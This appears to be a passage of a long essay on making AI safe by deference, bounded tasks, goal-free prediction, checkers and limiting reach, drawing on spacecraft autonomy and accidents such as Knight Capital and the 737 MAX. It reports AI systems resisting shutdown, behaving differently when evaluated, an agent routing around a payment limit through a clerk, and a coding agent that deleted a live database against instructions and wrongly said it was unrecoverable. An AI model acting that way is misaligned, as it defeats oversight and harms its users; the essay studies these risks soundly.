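A system can be safe without sharing people's aims if it reliably lets them correct it. The philosopher Elliott Thornley works on the shutdown problem: how to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He sees this as more an engineering problem than a philosophical one.

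The chess robot shows why deference is difficult to design. If its makers awarded it 10,000 points for being switched off, the same number it expects from playing on, it would leave the switch alone. But it wouldn't give up a single game to repair the switch if a wire came loose. If they awarded 11,000 points, it would score more by provoking someone into switching it off. The right award also changes as the robot's expected score from playing on changes. Deference, if designers can achieve it, removes the reason to resist correction, but it doesn't prevent harm that the system does before anyone tries to switch it off.

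### Finite tasks

Another approach leaves the system's indifference in place but removes its reasons to seek things like money and power. A translation program that must deliver one document by noon gains nothing from having either after the deadline.

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, the engineer Eric Drexler (2019) bases his view of advanced AI on this idea. He expects a growing collection of services that could together match a superintelligence, instead of a single mind pursuing its own ends. LessWrong's *AI Services (CAIS)* defines such a service as a system that delivers bounded results for a task, using bounded resources in bounded time. Drexler's examples include language translation, which he thinks could become superintelligent and remain safe. Some of the services would develop new AI, so advances in AI could lead to further advances without any system rewriting its own code.

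A deadline alone isn't enough. If the translation program maximises its chance of finishing by noon, it still gains by raising that chance from 99% to 99.9%, and it might take over a second computer to do so. Designers can make the program accept any result that is good enough, or penalise it for the resources it uses. With a penalty, stronger optimisation helps, because a better optimiser wastes less. Özkural proposes a system that stops when it has used up its budget and waits for a new command.

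A series of bounded tasks can still become unbounded if a person or another program keeps issuing new ones. Drexler himself warns that services could also help people build dangerous agents, give bad actors new abilities and make applications more addictive. He thinks researchers need to study how to prevent agent-like behaviour from emerging in a collection of services. Bengio and colleagues think agents confined to one field, such as driving, might be safe enough to operate, but warn that several could collude.

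### Prediction without goals

Advice is a harder case than translation because its value depends on what people do with it. A medical adviser that is scored on whether patients recover gains by frightening them into accepting the treatment it favours. It would have no such incentive if it were scored on how accurately it forecasts the result of each treatment. Drexler draws this distinction, but he concedes that competition may still favour systems whose messages appeal to people for the wrong reasons.

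Bengio and colleagues extend the idea to every question with their Scientist AI. They describe an agent as having intelligence, goals and affordances, meaning the ability to act on the world, and argue that most loss-of-control risks require all three. Scientist AI has no goals and almost no affordances, since it can only report how probable an answer is.

They say a system has a goal if it prefers one outcome to another. A program that sorts mushrooms into edible and poisonous, and learns only to match the evidence, has no preference. It would have one if its developer doubled the weight on one of the two answers. Ordinary language models learn by imitating text that people wrote, including people who lie or cling to power. The Scientist AI would receive the same text as evidence that somebody wrote it, and would have to estimate separately whether it was true.

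*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) adds a training rule that no effect of a prediction after release may influence which version of the system the developers keep. Suppose a company releases several election forecasters and keeps the most accurate. A forecaster that moves voters towards its own forecast will look accurate, so the company will unintentionally select for influence. Under the rule, developers may judge versions only against a fixed set of data.

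The 2026 paper then gives an upper bound on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor. It groups possible predictors by how far they fall short of the ideal one. Let *R* be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and *C* the most that training could multiply that share. This chance is at most *C* × *R*. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were a thousand, it would be at most one in a million.

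Those figures are invented, and the proof gives no real ones. The argument for a tiny *R* is that serious harm would require many false assurances that are consistent with one another. If a plan needed thirty, and a faulty predictor gave each with an independent chance of one half, about one faulty predictor in a billion would give all thirty. But a hidden goal inside the network would be a common cause of these errors, so they would not be independent. Bengio and colleagues reply that a coordinated pattern of errors would worsen the predictor's training score, which seems plausible for large patterns and less certain for small ones. They specify what the processing of the training text must achieve but have not completed an algorithm for it, so their argument is about a design that nobody has fully built yet.

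The design also leaves some dangers in place. The 2026 guarantee does not cover unintentional errors, misuse, or any agent that someone builds by acting on the predictor's answers and feeding it the results. The proposed defence is a guardrail, in which the predictor estimates the log-odds of harm with and without its answer and withholds the answer if the increase exceeds a threshold. If answering would raise the chance of harm from 1% to 2%, for example, the log-odds would rise by about 0.7, so the predictor would withhold the answer if the threshold were lower than that.

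### The demand for agents

A system without goals is no longer goal-seeking, so this part of the case partly answers a different question. It shows that people could have a great deal of intelligence without the danger, but not that a goal-seeking system can be made safe. Someone who wants a machine to run a warehouse or respond to an attack on a computer network at night needs one that can act on its own.

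Drexler thinks competition gives people little incentive to hand strategic decisions to AI. Bengio and colleagues think competition between companies and between countries already favours more autonomous systems. The rapid growth in AI agents since 2025 supports Bengio and colleagues' view of autonomy in general, though much of that growth is in routine work rather than strategic decisions.

Bengio and colleagues would therefore also use the Scientist AI to check the actions of ordinary agents. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes to install a software patch. The predictor estimates the consequences, and a separate layer of software compares them with fixed safety thresholds before it permits the action. The paper still recommends independent verification and operational controls around the whole system.

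A checker limits what an agent can do without removing any will it has to do harm. Bengio and colleagues say the checker must be at least as capable as the agent it guards. A cap on all AI systems would therefore weaken the checkers along with the agents, but a cap on only general, autonomous systems would allow the checkers to remain more capable than the agents.

### Verifying motives

A developer who claims to have removed a goal-seeking system's will to do harm has to show it, and the obvious evidence is good behaviour in tests. If the system does no harm in 3,000 independent tests that resemble real use, we can be 95% confident that its rate of harm is below one in a thousand. At that rate, a system that acts a million times a day could still do harm a thousand times a day.

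Good behaviour in tests doesn't establish that a system has safe motives if it can tell tests from real use. The 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues cites research in which AI systems detected that people were evaluating them and changed their behaviour, and other research in which systems resisted shutdown before completing their objectives. Neither finding proves a lasting harmful motive. But together they mean that test results are weaker evidence about motives than about skill, because a model can fake good behaviour but can't fake solving a problem.

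Researchers can also try to learn what a system believes, which they call eliciting latent knowledge. The Scientist AI would have to state its reasons as sentences, each with a probability, and training would penalise it for reasons that didn't support its conclusion. Bengio and colleagues accept that a network may still hold beliefs it can't put into sentences. They also suggest a statistical test for intention, based on whether a system reliably reaches a result that undirected behaviour would almost never reach. The test can expose a motive after the system has acted, or in a simulation it mistakes for reality, but a system that shows no such pattern may still be waiting to act.

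*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that no program can correctly judge the safety of every agent. For any checker that reads an agent's code and always answers "safe" or "unsafe", it is possible to build an agent that runs the checker on its own code and does the opposite, making a harmless request if the answer is "unsafe" and a dangerous one if it is "safe". The checker is wrong about that agent whichever answer it gives. The paper argues that restricting the checker to a small collection of agents doesn't help, because deciding which agents it works for is the same problem.

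The proof rules out less than the title suggests. A checker could answer "safe" only when it finds a mathematical proof of safety within a time limit, and "unsafe" otherwise. It would answer "unsafe" to the contrary agent, wrongly rejecting a harmless system. Such a checker would never approve a dangerous agent, provided its proofs cover everything that counts as harm, but it would also reject many useful agents, including any too complicated for a proof. Nobody has produced a safety proof of this kind for a large language model.

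Omohundro's journal paper on the drives, *Autonomous technology and the greater human good* (2014), proposes using formal methods, which are mathematical proofs about software, to create autonomous systems that are "provably safe but limited". More powerful systems would follow in stages, with high confidence in safety at each one, so even this plan begins by limiting ability.

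## The case for limiting reach, and the example of uncrewed spacecraft

People who favour limiting a system's reach argue that they can find out what it is able to touch, though they may never know for certain what its goals are or how intelligent it is. If an industrial robot arm extends two metres, a person who stays three metres away is safe from it, whatever goal its program has. That distance also protects people if the program has a fault or an intruder takes control of it. Limiting reach therefore helps with accidents and misuse, while removing a system's own harmful goals does little about either.

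Uncrewed spacecraft are a good example because some act for hours or days without a person approving each step. An engineer can give a spacecraft a great deal of autonomy but very little intelligence, and can decide separately what its machinery can do.

Space agencies have practical reasons to want autonomy, since signals take a long time to arrive and ground staff are expensive. Operating OSIRIS-REx, a probe that collected material from an asteroid, cost $283 million over nine years, according to *LLMSat* (Maranto, 2024), a thesis on putting a language model in charge of a space probe.

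### What bounds a space probe

A rover on Mars is safe mostly because it is far from people. Mars is on average about 225 million kilometres from Earth, according to the Jet Propulsion Laboratory's news release *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026). Even if a rover there did the most harmful thing its wheels and arm allow, nobody would be hurt.

A probe also has a fixed supply of fuel and power. The two Voyager probes, which NASA launched in 1977, get their electricity from decaying plutonium and lose about four watts a year, so engineers have had to switch off one instrument after another. If someone installed Omohundro's chess robot on a Voyager, it would still have the same reasons to gather money and computers, but it would have no way to get them.

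A spacecraft's few moving parts also limit what it can do. A typical probe can fire its thrusters, turn itself, point an antenna and run its instruments, and a rover can also drive and move an arm. Neither can make new tools.

The radio link also carries little data. Voyager 1 normally sends data home at 160 bits a second. If a program on board took up 10 gigabytes, which is small for a modern language model, it would need about 16 years to send a copy of itself to Earth. Sending commands to the spacecraft requires a very large dish, which keeps most intruders out.

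Finally, when the computers on most spacecraft detect a problem with a key system, they shut down everything nonessential and wait for instructions from Earth, according to MIT Technology Review. Engineers call this safe mode. It works because a probe coasting between planets can safely do nothing for a week. Doing nothing would be dangerous for a lander halfway through its descent or a driverless car in the fast lane.

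Distance and fuel limit any program, however intelligent, because calculation can't shorten the distance to Earth. But safe mode is software, so a program with enough access to the spacecraft's computers could in principle switch it off.

### Spacecraft that made their own decisions

JPL's *Computer Program Assumes Spacecraft Command* announced in May 1999 that NASA had let a program called Remote Agent fly Deep Space 1, a probe nearly 120 million kilometres from Earth. A signal took almost seven minutes to reach it. Ground controllers would normally have sent the probe a long series of detailed commands, but Remote Agent received goals and worked out the commands itself.

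Less than 24 hours into the test, the program started the probe's ion engine but failed to turn it off. According to JPL's *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* (1999), the team paused the experiment and traced the fault to a timing error between two parts of the software, using a list of possible causes that the program had produced. Three days after the pause, Remote Agent flew the probe for another six hours. Across the two sessions, the team simulated four breakdowns, including a camera that wouldn't switch off and a thruster that wouldn't switch on. Remote Agent revised its plan to allow for the camera's extra power use and changed to a different set of thrusters.

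The team had run the program about 3,000 times on Earth without seeing the timing error. If those runs had all resembled the real flight, they would have been good evidence that such a fault was rarer than one in a thousand. The error appeared on the first day, which suggests that the runs didn't resemble the flight closely enough. The probe's limited reach mattered more here than the testing. The engine that the program couldn't turn off endangered only the mission, and people could still take back control.

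NASA gave its Earth Observing-1 (EO-1) satellite a longer period of independence. *The EO-1 Autonomous Sciencecraft* (Sherwood, Chien and colleagues, 2007) describes how, from January 2004, software on board analysed the satellite's pictures and changed its plans in response. Over the volcano Etna, for example, it counted the unusually hot points in an image and compared the total with an earlier count. If the number had changed, it could send the picture to Earth and plan another observation. If not, it could move on to the next target on a list that people had sent from the ground. SpaceNews reported an early success at Mount Erebus in Antarctica, where the software detected heat from a lava lake and reprogrammed the camera to take more pictures.

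By 2007 this software was the satellite's main planning system. JPL counts 67,104 images over the whole mission, which ended in 2017, and 1,470 runs of the onboard science routine. Of those runs, 257 found something that triggered a response.

Its designers ran it on the processor of the satellite's data recorder rather than on the main flight computer. Before any command went out, a separate layer of the software checked that the radio was in the right mode and the battery had enough charge. Many of these checks duplicated others in the satellite's fault protection. Sherwood and colleagues took these precautions because losing the satellite would have set back the idea of autonomous spacecraft.

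Rovers on Mars now make more of their own decisions. According to JPL's *Autonomous Systems Help NASA's Perseverance Do More Science on Mars*, planners choose the general route of Perseverance, which landed in 2021, and a program called AutoNav steers it between boulders. The paper *Autonomous robotics is driving Perseverance rover's progress on Mars* reports that AutoNav evaluated 88% of the 17.7 kilometres the rover drove in its first Martian year. The longest stretch without human review was 699.9 metres. Another program, AEGIS, picks rocks for the rover's instruments to examine, ranking them by priorities that scientists set. JPL says the constraints on AEGIS include avoiding collisions and protecting the instruments from the Sun.

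In December 2025 a much more intelligent system planned two of Perseverance's drives. Engineers at JPL gave Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, the images and slope data that human planners use. It identified boulder fields and sand ripples and produced a path of waypoints, places where the rover stops to take up new instructions. The engineers tested the commands on a virtual copy of the rover, checking more than 500,000 variables, before sending them to Mars. The rover drove 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres two days later. Anthropic points out that a signal takes about twenty minutes to reach a Mars rover, so nobody on Earth could have steered it in real time.

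Claude could do far more than Remote Agent or the software on EO-1, but it had less direct control over the machine. Remote Agent issued commands to a spacecraft in flight, whereas Claude wrote a plan that engineers tested and could have rejected. This arrangement was practical for JPL because a parked rover loses little by waiting for a check.

### Ending a mission on purpose

NASA flew the Galileo probe into Jupiter in September 2003 and the Cassini probe into Saturn in September 2017, destroying both. Both were nearly out of fuel, and without it NASA could not have steered them away from moons that may have oceans under their ice. A collision could have contaminated the water with microbes from Earth.

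This case challenges the idea that a machine becomes safe as it runs down. A probe with an empty tank has lost almost all of its useful abilities but can still do harm by drifting, which requires no intelligence or goal. NASA therefore used the last of each probe's fuel to dispose of it while it still responded to commands.

Disposal also worked because neither probe had a goal that conflicted with it. A version of Cassini whose only goal was to collect data for as long as possible would have had a reason to ignore the order, just as the chess robot has a reason to disable its switch. The engineers' plan would have limited even that version to some extent, because a distant pass of Saturn's moon Titan four days before the end had already put Cassini on a path into the planet, and it had almost no fuel left to change course. Engineers can use this kind of safeguard only if they plan it before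 the system has a chance to resist.

### How far the example goes

Spacecraft have weak computers as well as a short reach, so we can't tell from their safety record whether limited intelligence or limited reach kept them safe. The processor that ran EO-1's software handled about 8 million instructions a second, while an ordinary laptop of the time handled two or three billion. Sherwood and colleagues say that making a new plan took tens of minutes, and that they had to simplify the planner's model of the satellite to only a handful of resources. Most of the science routines were simple threshold tests on image brightness.

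To separate the effects of reach from those of intelligence, someone would have to give a highly intelligent system a spacecraft's body, leave it in charge for a long time, and watch what it did. The Claude drives are the closest real case. They show that engineers can make a planner far more intelligent without giving it more reach. But there were only two drives, people approved both plans, and nobody had reason to think the model would try anything other than a safe route. Distance also protected people only from the rover, since the model was running on a computer on Earth.

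In his thesis, Maranto put a language model in charge of a simulated probe exploring Enceladus, one of Saturn's moons, in the video game *Kerbal Space Program*. The model's planning got worse as missions became more complicated. Better prompts helped, and so did carefully choosing how much authority it had over the spacecraft. The results date from 2024 and today's models would probably do better, but his design lets engineers adjust the model's authority without changing the model itself.

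A much more intelligent program on a real probe could still use its radio to send scientists false data, or to try to exploit a flaw in the ground computers that process its pictures. Its reach would then include whatever those people and computers did in response. This is not a concern with a program that counts hot spots on volcanoes.

Limits also failed to prevent an accident in April 2005. A NASA spacecraft called DART (not the later mission of the same name that struck an asteroid) was supposed to approach a small satellite and manoeuvre around it without human help. Faulty navigation data made it fire its thrusters far too often and misjudge its distance, and it bumped into the satellite. Its collision-avoidance system relied on the same faulty data, so it failed too. The fuel limit ended the mission only after the collision, when DART's tank was nearly empty and it began its planned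 retirement less than four minutes after the impact. The designers had given DART no means of receiving commands in flight, which kept intruders out but also prevented anyone on the ground from intervening.

The satellite survived. The accident happened because the satellite was within DART's reach, even though DART had no intent to harm it and its software wasn't especially intelligent.

A spacecraft near Earth has many objects within reach. *Autonomy Has Outpaced International Space Law* (Ormsbee, 2025) reports more than 7,000 active satellites and describes several close calls. In 2021 a SpaceX Starlink satellite came dangerously near one belonging to its rival OneWeb, even though both companies' automated systems had detected the risk. China's space station, with a crew on board, moved to avoid Starlink satellites twice that year. SpaceX's satellites made tens of thousands of automatic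 avoidance manoeuvres in the first half of 2024.

Ormsbee worries that these systems now interact with one another faster than their operators can talk. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty requires countries to consult before doing anything that might interfere harmfully with others in space, a rule that works only if there is time to do so. Two satellites could each make a sensible swerve and collide as a result. The collision would also scatter debris that could hit other satellites. Each satellite still has a small tank and few moving parts, but it lacks the strongest protection a Mars rover offers, which is distance.

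Distance and limited fuel would protect people much less from a machine that could build more machines. Özkural wants to use partly autonomous AI, held to his limits on region and energy, for prospecting, mining, construction and repair on Mars and in the rest of the solar system. But mining and construction are most of what a factory needs. If one machine could build a copy of itself from local materials in a year, and every copy did the same, there would be about a thousand of them after ten years and a billion after thirty. Each could have a tiny reach while their total reach kept growing, and the fuel the first one carried from Earth would no longer matter. Nobody has built a machine like this. The limit on a probe holds partly because it can't get supplies, and designers would have to build that restriction into a mining robot.

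### Luuk's three pathways

Luuk, who works on machine learning at the drug company Pfizer, argues for limiting reach without relying on the example of spacecraft. He divides an agent's effect on the world into three pathways and writes the total as IKC + KC + C, where *I* is intelligence, *K* is knowledge relevant to the task, and *C* is reach, which he calls control. Each variable runs from 0 to 1.

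A system that controls the gates of a dam could flood the valley by opening them at random, which takes only *C*. With the operating manual, it could open them in the order and at the hour that would do the most damage, which also takes knowledge (*KC*). With intelligence, it might use river data to work out a method that no manual contains (*IKC*). If the system has no connection to the gates and can't communicate with anyone who can open them, all three terms are zero.

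The formula makes reach look far more important than intelligence. Suppose reach (*C*) is 0.5, *K* is 0.8 and intelligence (*I*) is 0.9. The total is 0.36 + 0.40 + 0.50, or 1.26. Cutting intelligence to 0.1, a ninth of its value, lowers the total by about a quarter, to 0.94. Cutting reach to a ninth instead lowers the total to 0.14.

But this result follows from the way Luuk wrote the formula. *C* appears in every term and *I* in only one, so even with perfect knowledge, raising intelligence from zero to its maximum can increase the total only by half, from 2*C* to 3*C*. Luuk calls the sum an accounting device, not a calibrated law, and says he chose the simplest form that gives zero when reach is zero. The sizes of the terms should therefore not be read as evidence. The formula does establish, as a matter of logic, that two of the three pathways remain open to a system with no intelligence.

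It also leaves out the possibility that a system uses its intelligence to gain more reach, which is the main worry of people who want a cap on intelligence. Luuk deals with that separately. He says a superintelligent system could gain catastrophic power within minutes or weeks only if it already had the knowledge it needed or acquired it quickly, turned that knowledge into control quickly, and then used the control to do harm. He thinks acquiring the knowledge and turning it into control would usually be slow.

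His argument about knowledge is that reasoning can't replace experiments. Archimedes was probably as gifted as Einstein, but he couldn't have discovered relativity because he lacked the mathematics and measurements of the next two thousand years. Physicists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964 but didn't detect it until 2012. In Luuk's own industry, a brilliant idea for a drug still needs days or weeks of synthesis, weeks or months of toxicity tests and years of clinical trials. A superintelligent system would have better ideas than we do, but it would still have to wait for this work to be done.

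For control, he relies on deliberate obstacles, such as a physical key or a requirement that two people approve an action, which he calls putting "physics in the loop". Physical constraints already limit a Mars rover, but anyone who wants the same protection for a power station's software has to build it.

### How much faster intelligence makes discovery

Luuk then estimates how much a more intelligent agent gains when it searches for discoveries. At each step the agent chooses one idea to test from a pool in which a fraction *r* are productive. Its selection skill, β, is the chance that it identifies the best idea available. Otherwise it picks at random and succeeds with probability *r*. The chance that it picks a productive idea is therefore

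π(β) = β + (1 − β)*r*

and the speed-up from having more skill is the ratio of the two chances:

speed-up = [β_high + (1 − β_high)*r*] ÷ [β_low + (1 − β_low)*r*]

If one agent has a selection skill of 0.9, another has 0.1, and one idea in ten is productive, the more skilled agent succeeds with probability 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.91. The other succeeds with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19. The more skilled agent is therefore about 4.8 times as fast.

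If half the ideas were productive, the speed-up would be only about 1.7, because guessing would work nearly as well. If one in a hundred were, it would be about 8.3. As productive ideas get rarer, the speed-up approaches a limit of 0.9 ÷ 0.1, or 9. Luuk sees this as a dilemma for people who expect a superintelligent system to advance suddenly. Intelligence brings a large advantage only when most ideas fail, but in physical science, every test also takes a long time in those cases.

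The ceiling of 9 is less reassuring than it sounds because it depends on the two skill values Luuk chose. The value of 0.1 for a human researcher does not come from a measurement. If it were 0.009, the ceiling would be 100. The formula shows that the advantage has a limit for any given pair of agents, but not whether that limit is low.

### The simulation

Luuk tested the argument with a simulated agent that searches for improvements among 100 possible ideas, many of which it can test only after confirming others. In most versions he added ideas that could never help. Each test took a fixed time, however intelligent the agent was: one unit in the digital setting and 100 in the physical one. In some versions he delayed the testing of ten ideas that many others depended on, to represent actions that need someone's authorization. Testing a delayed idea took 20 times as long as usual in the digital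 setting and five times as long in the physical one.

He ran six scenarios at five levels of skill, 100 times each, and measured how long the agent took to find every improvement it could.

| Scenario | Time at skill 0.1 | Time at skill 0.9 | Speed-up from skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most knowledge already available, no useless ideas | 22.0 | 12.2 | 1.8 |
| Most knowledge already available, many useless ideas | 97.8 | 13.1 | 7.5 |
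| Digital, no delays | 90.3 | 10.5 | 8.6 |
| Digital, with authorization delays | 146 | 51.5 | 2.8 |
| Physical, no delays | 8,753 | 979 | 8.9 |
| Physical, with authorization delays | 10,093 | 1,846 | 5.5 |

Luuk emphasises that delays slow the more intelligent agent most. In the digital setting, delays made the agent with a skill of 0.9 take 4.9 times as long, but the agent with a skill of 0.1 only 1.6 times as long. The skilled agent wastes little time on bad ideas, so waiting for permission takes up most of its time. It also leaves the delayed ideas until last, when it has nothing else to do while it waits. Even an agent with perfect skill needed 902 units of time in the physical setting without delays, compared with 9.4 in the digital one.

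The same table supports capping intelligence more than Luuk's title suggests. Without delays, lowering the agent's skill from 0.9 to 0.1 made it take 8.6 times as long in the digital setting and 8.9 times as long in the physical one. The delays slowed the skilled agent by a factor of 4.9 in the digital setting and 1.9 in the physical one. At the settings Luuk chose, cutting intelligence slowed the agent more than limiting its reach did, and combining the two slowed it the most.

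This depends on the length of the delays. The extra time in the table is about what two delayed tests would add. By that rough estimate, in both settings each authorization would have to take nearly 40 times as long as an ordinary test to slow the agent as much as the cut in skill does. That is easy to reach in software. If a test takes one second, a person would need more than 40 seconds just to read the request, and an hour-long approval would slow the agent far more than the cut in skill does. It is a lot to ask in laboratory work, where an authorization for a month-long experiment would have to take more than three years. So the simulation supports authorization delays most strongly in digital systems, which Luuk himself thinks are the hardest to protect.

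### The assumptions behind the results

That conclusion holds only if the agent has to go through the delays. In the simulation it does, because it can't find the last improvements without testing the delayed ideas. But the company agent that couldn't make payments got around its limit by having the accounts clerk make one. Luuk's simulation rules out the behaviour that people who want a cap fear most. It also understates how well limits on reach can work, because every request eventually succeeds, whereas a real supervisor can refuse.

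Agents in the simulation use intelligence almost only to choose what to test next. They all end up with roughly the same improvements, but the more intelligent ones get there sooner. Real scientists also invent better tests. Luuk replies that new instruments and methods must themselves be tested at the usual speed, but he accepts that they could make later experiments much faster and that his model doesn't capture this.

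The agent also works alone and tests one idea at a time, whereas a thousand copies could test a thousand ideas at once. Luuk answers that many discoveries depend on earlier ones, so extra copies shorten the work less than one might expect, and that running a thousand laboratories already requires a great deal of reach. This answer is good for chemistry but much weaker for software, where copies are easy to make and the laboratory is a computer the agent already has.

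He says the simulation illustrates his argument and does not model any real AI system. The simulation leaves out competition between developers, and discoveries that come from reasoning alone or from combining earlier results. He calls on researchers to test the speed-up limit and the effect of delays on real agents.

### Luuk's reply to people who would cap intelligence

Luuk accepts that lower intelligence slows the agent in every scenario, but he gives several reasons for limiting its reach and knowledge instead. He argues that if a system improves itself quickly, nobody could reduce its intelligence fast enough to keep up, so people must have contained it in advance. If it improves slowly enough for people to reduce its intelligence, they also have time to restrict its access and knowledge.

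The first half of this argument works against a cap imposed on a system already running, but not against a limit on training, like those in the treaty proposals, because that also applies in advance. The second half shows that limits on reach would work in a slow case, but not that they would work better than a cap, and a developer with time to impose either could impose both.

His other reasons are stronger. Two come from Bostrom, who argues that a system with limited intelligence is less useful, and that drastically limiting one system does not stop another, unlimited one from becoming superintelligent. The second is an objection to a cap that only some developers accept, and it partly applies to limits on reach too, because a careless company can give its system access to anything. Luuk admits that companies have commercial reasons to do this and to remove approval steps that slow their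 products down.

The strongest reason to limit reach comes from Luuk's formula, in which a cap on intelligence leaves open the two pathways that need no intelligence. An AI agent with the password to a hospital's records could delete them all by mistake, and making it less intelligent would not help. He wants developers to keep models in an advisory role by default and to require explicit approval, rate limits and a log for anything the models do on their own. He also wants people who run important systems to divide up sensitive knowledge so that no single breach reveals it all.

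He considers the possibility that a clever system would talk someone into giving it more access, and proposes arranging things so that persuading one person isn't enough. If a transfer needs approval from two people through separate channels, a clerk who falls for a false invoice can't pay it alone. A system could still try to persuade both, and each additional approval slows ordinary work.

Luuk says one objection would defeat his argument if it were true. Perhaps every sufficiently complex system has a flaw that leads to its most important controls, and a superintelligent system would always find it. Limits on reach would then eventually fail, and the only protection left would be to give the superintelligent system acceptable goals. Luuk doubts that superintelligence would guarantee success. The attacker would have to find the flaw, get the information and access needed to exploit it,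 and finish before anyone responded, and each of these depends on how people built the system under attack. The agents that broke into Hugging Face attacked a platform that had none of the physical keys Luuk would put on a dam.

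## Are less intelligent systems less dangerous?

Capping intelligence is worthwhile only if less intelligent systems do less harm. Whether they do depends on the kind of harm: accidents, deliberate violations of the limits people set, or the worst damage a system could do. A more intelligent system can have fewer accidents and still do far more damage when it goes wrong.

### Simple systems that did great harm

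On 1 August 2012 a trading program lost Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's 2013 order against the firm, the program split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the stock exchanges. Engineers had installed new code on seven of its eight servers and missed the last. The new code reused a signal that had once switched on an old function called Power Peg, which was still on the eighth server, so the signal activated it there. Power Peg was designed to keep sending orders until a counter showed that the customer's order had been filled. Engineers had moved that counter in 2005 without retesting Power Peg, and it no longer stopped when an order was filled. While handling 212 small customer orders, the program traded 397 million shares.

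Power Peg's only goal was to fill orders, and it could spend Knight's money faster than anyone could follow. More intelligence would have helped, since any clerk would have noticed buying far too much. But subtracting the shares bought from the shares ordered would have worked too, as would a fixed limit on spending. The commission fined Knight $12 million for lacking adequate controls. The engineers' intelligence made things worse for a while. While looking for the fault, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which started Power Peg on those as well.

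The Boeing 737 MAX had a flight-control function called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor showed the wings meeting the air at too steep an angle. It could do so again each time the pilots corrected it. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed in October 2018 with 189 people on board, and Indonesia's accident investigators found that its sensor was reading about 21 degrees too high. The crew brought the nose back up more than twenty times before they lost control. Less than five months later, an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed after another false reading, killing 157 people. Its left sensor showed about 75 degrees while the right one showed about 15.

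MCAS took its readings from only one of the two sensors. A more intelligent program might have worked out that a reading of 75 degrees was absurd, but the repair needed very little intelligence. Boeing's revised software compares the sensors and switches MCAS off if they disagree. MCAS also now pushes the nose down only once each time the angle gets too steep, and never harder than the pilots can counter by pulling back. Those last two changes limit how much MCAS can do. Boeing had done the opposite during development, when it raised the limit on how far MCAS could move the stabiliser at one time from 0.6 degrees to 2.5, making the function about four times as powerful but no more intelligent.

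In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, an American software investor, was trying out Replit's coding agent. After he told it to make no more changes, it ran a command that emptied his application's live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. Its task was to get the application working, and it could act on real data because Replit hadn't separated the development database from the live one. Some headlines said the agent had wiped a company's code, but Lemkin and Replit's chief executive both described a deleted database. The agent told Lemkin that the data couldn't be recovered, but he then recovered it. These details come from his posts and the company's replies, because there was no official investigation like the ones into Knight and MCAS.

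It is less clear that more intelligence would have helped here, since the instruction was plain. A cleverer agent would probably have known that the data was recoverable, but it might have run the command anyway. When Lemkin asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had panicked. Williams and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, give a reason to distrust such answers. They think AI systems may produce plausible but false explanations, like those given by people whose brain halves have been surgically disconnected. In these people, the left half will confidently invent reasons for what the right half did. Replit responded to the incident by separating the two databases and adding a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything.

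In all three cases, reach determined how much damage the system could do, as Luuk argues. Someone who favours a cap can accept that, since none of the systems did anything to extend its reach, and the damage stopped when people disconnected the software or grounded the aircraft. Engineers could have worked out beforehand the most each system could do. But *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, which rejects the simple rule that more capable AI is more dangerous, points out that limited systems can be hard to control if people deploy them widely or connect them to important decisions. By the time regulators grounded the 737 MAX in March 2019, airlines were flying almost 400 of them.

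### Whether more intelligence prevents accidents

Opponents of a cap can use the same cases to argue that a cap would do harm. If mistakes cause most of the damage, and more intelligent systems make fewer mistakes, then trading programs and aircraft should be more intelligent.

Mistakes did most of the damage in the early record. Williams and Yampolskiy reviewed the 92 incidents then listed in a public database of AI failures and found some malicious intent in eight. In six of these, the malice came from people who, for example, manipulated chatbots into producing hate speech. In the other two, the AI itself could be seen as malicious. Computer opponents in a video game exploited a bug to overpower the players, and Wikipedia editing programs made competing changes on behalf of their creators. The count dates from before companies deployed AI agents widely, so it is weak evidence about how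 often agents break rules today.

There is also good evidence that more capable models make fewer mistakes. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) tested several sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 models. Larger models did better on both easy and hard questions, and performance improved fastest with size on the hardest ones. In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model, OpenAI says that Astra makes substantially fewer factual errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

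Making fewer mistakes per task doesn't guarantee fewer accidents, because people give a better system more to do. Suppose a company's agent makes a serious mistake in one task out of a thousand, and the company replaces it with one that is ten times as reliable. If the company gives the new agent fifty times as many tasks, it will have five times as many accidents. Some of the new tasks will also be ones nobody would have trusted the old agent to do.

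The argument also assumes that the system's goals include avoiding the accident. If Knight had used a highly intelligent program whose only objective was to send orders as quickly as possible, it would have detected within seconds that it was ruining the firm, but it would have had no reason to stop. An intelligent version of MCAS would have been safer only if its objective included keeping the aircraft in the air. Greater intelligence therefore prevents accidents only when a system also has acceptable goals.

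More sophisticated systems can also fail in new ways. Williams and Yampolskiy describe a fault called bursting in controllers that adapt to the machine they run. Unlike a controller with fixed settings, such as a thermostat, an adaptive controller keeps estimating how its machine responds. During a long calm period it receives too little information, and its estimates drift until it suddenly makes the machine swing back and forth. The swings provide the missing information, and the controller settles down again. Engineers who had watched it run smoothly for weeks would have had no way to predict the swings.

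The sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", published in 1984, holds that accidents are unavoidable in systems whose parts interact in complicated ways and are so tightly connected that a failure spreads before the operators understand it. By this reasoning, a more intelligent component may fail less often but make the whole system harder to understand. Other researchers have studied organisations that ran hazardous systems for long periods and avoided major accidents through constant training, backup equipment and a strong priority on safety. So the theory doesn't show that intelligent components always make things worse. Their effect depends partly on whether the operators can still follow what is happening.

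### Errors that serve no goal

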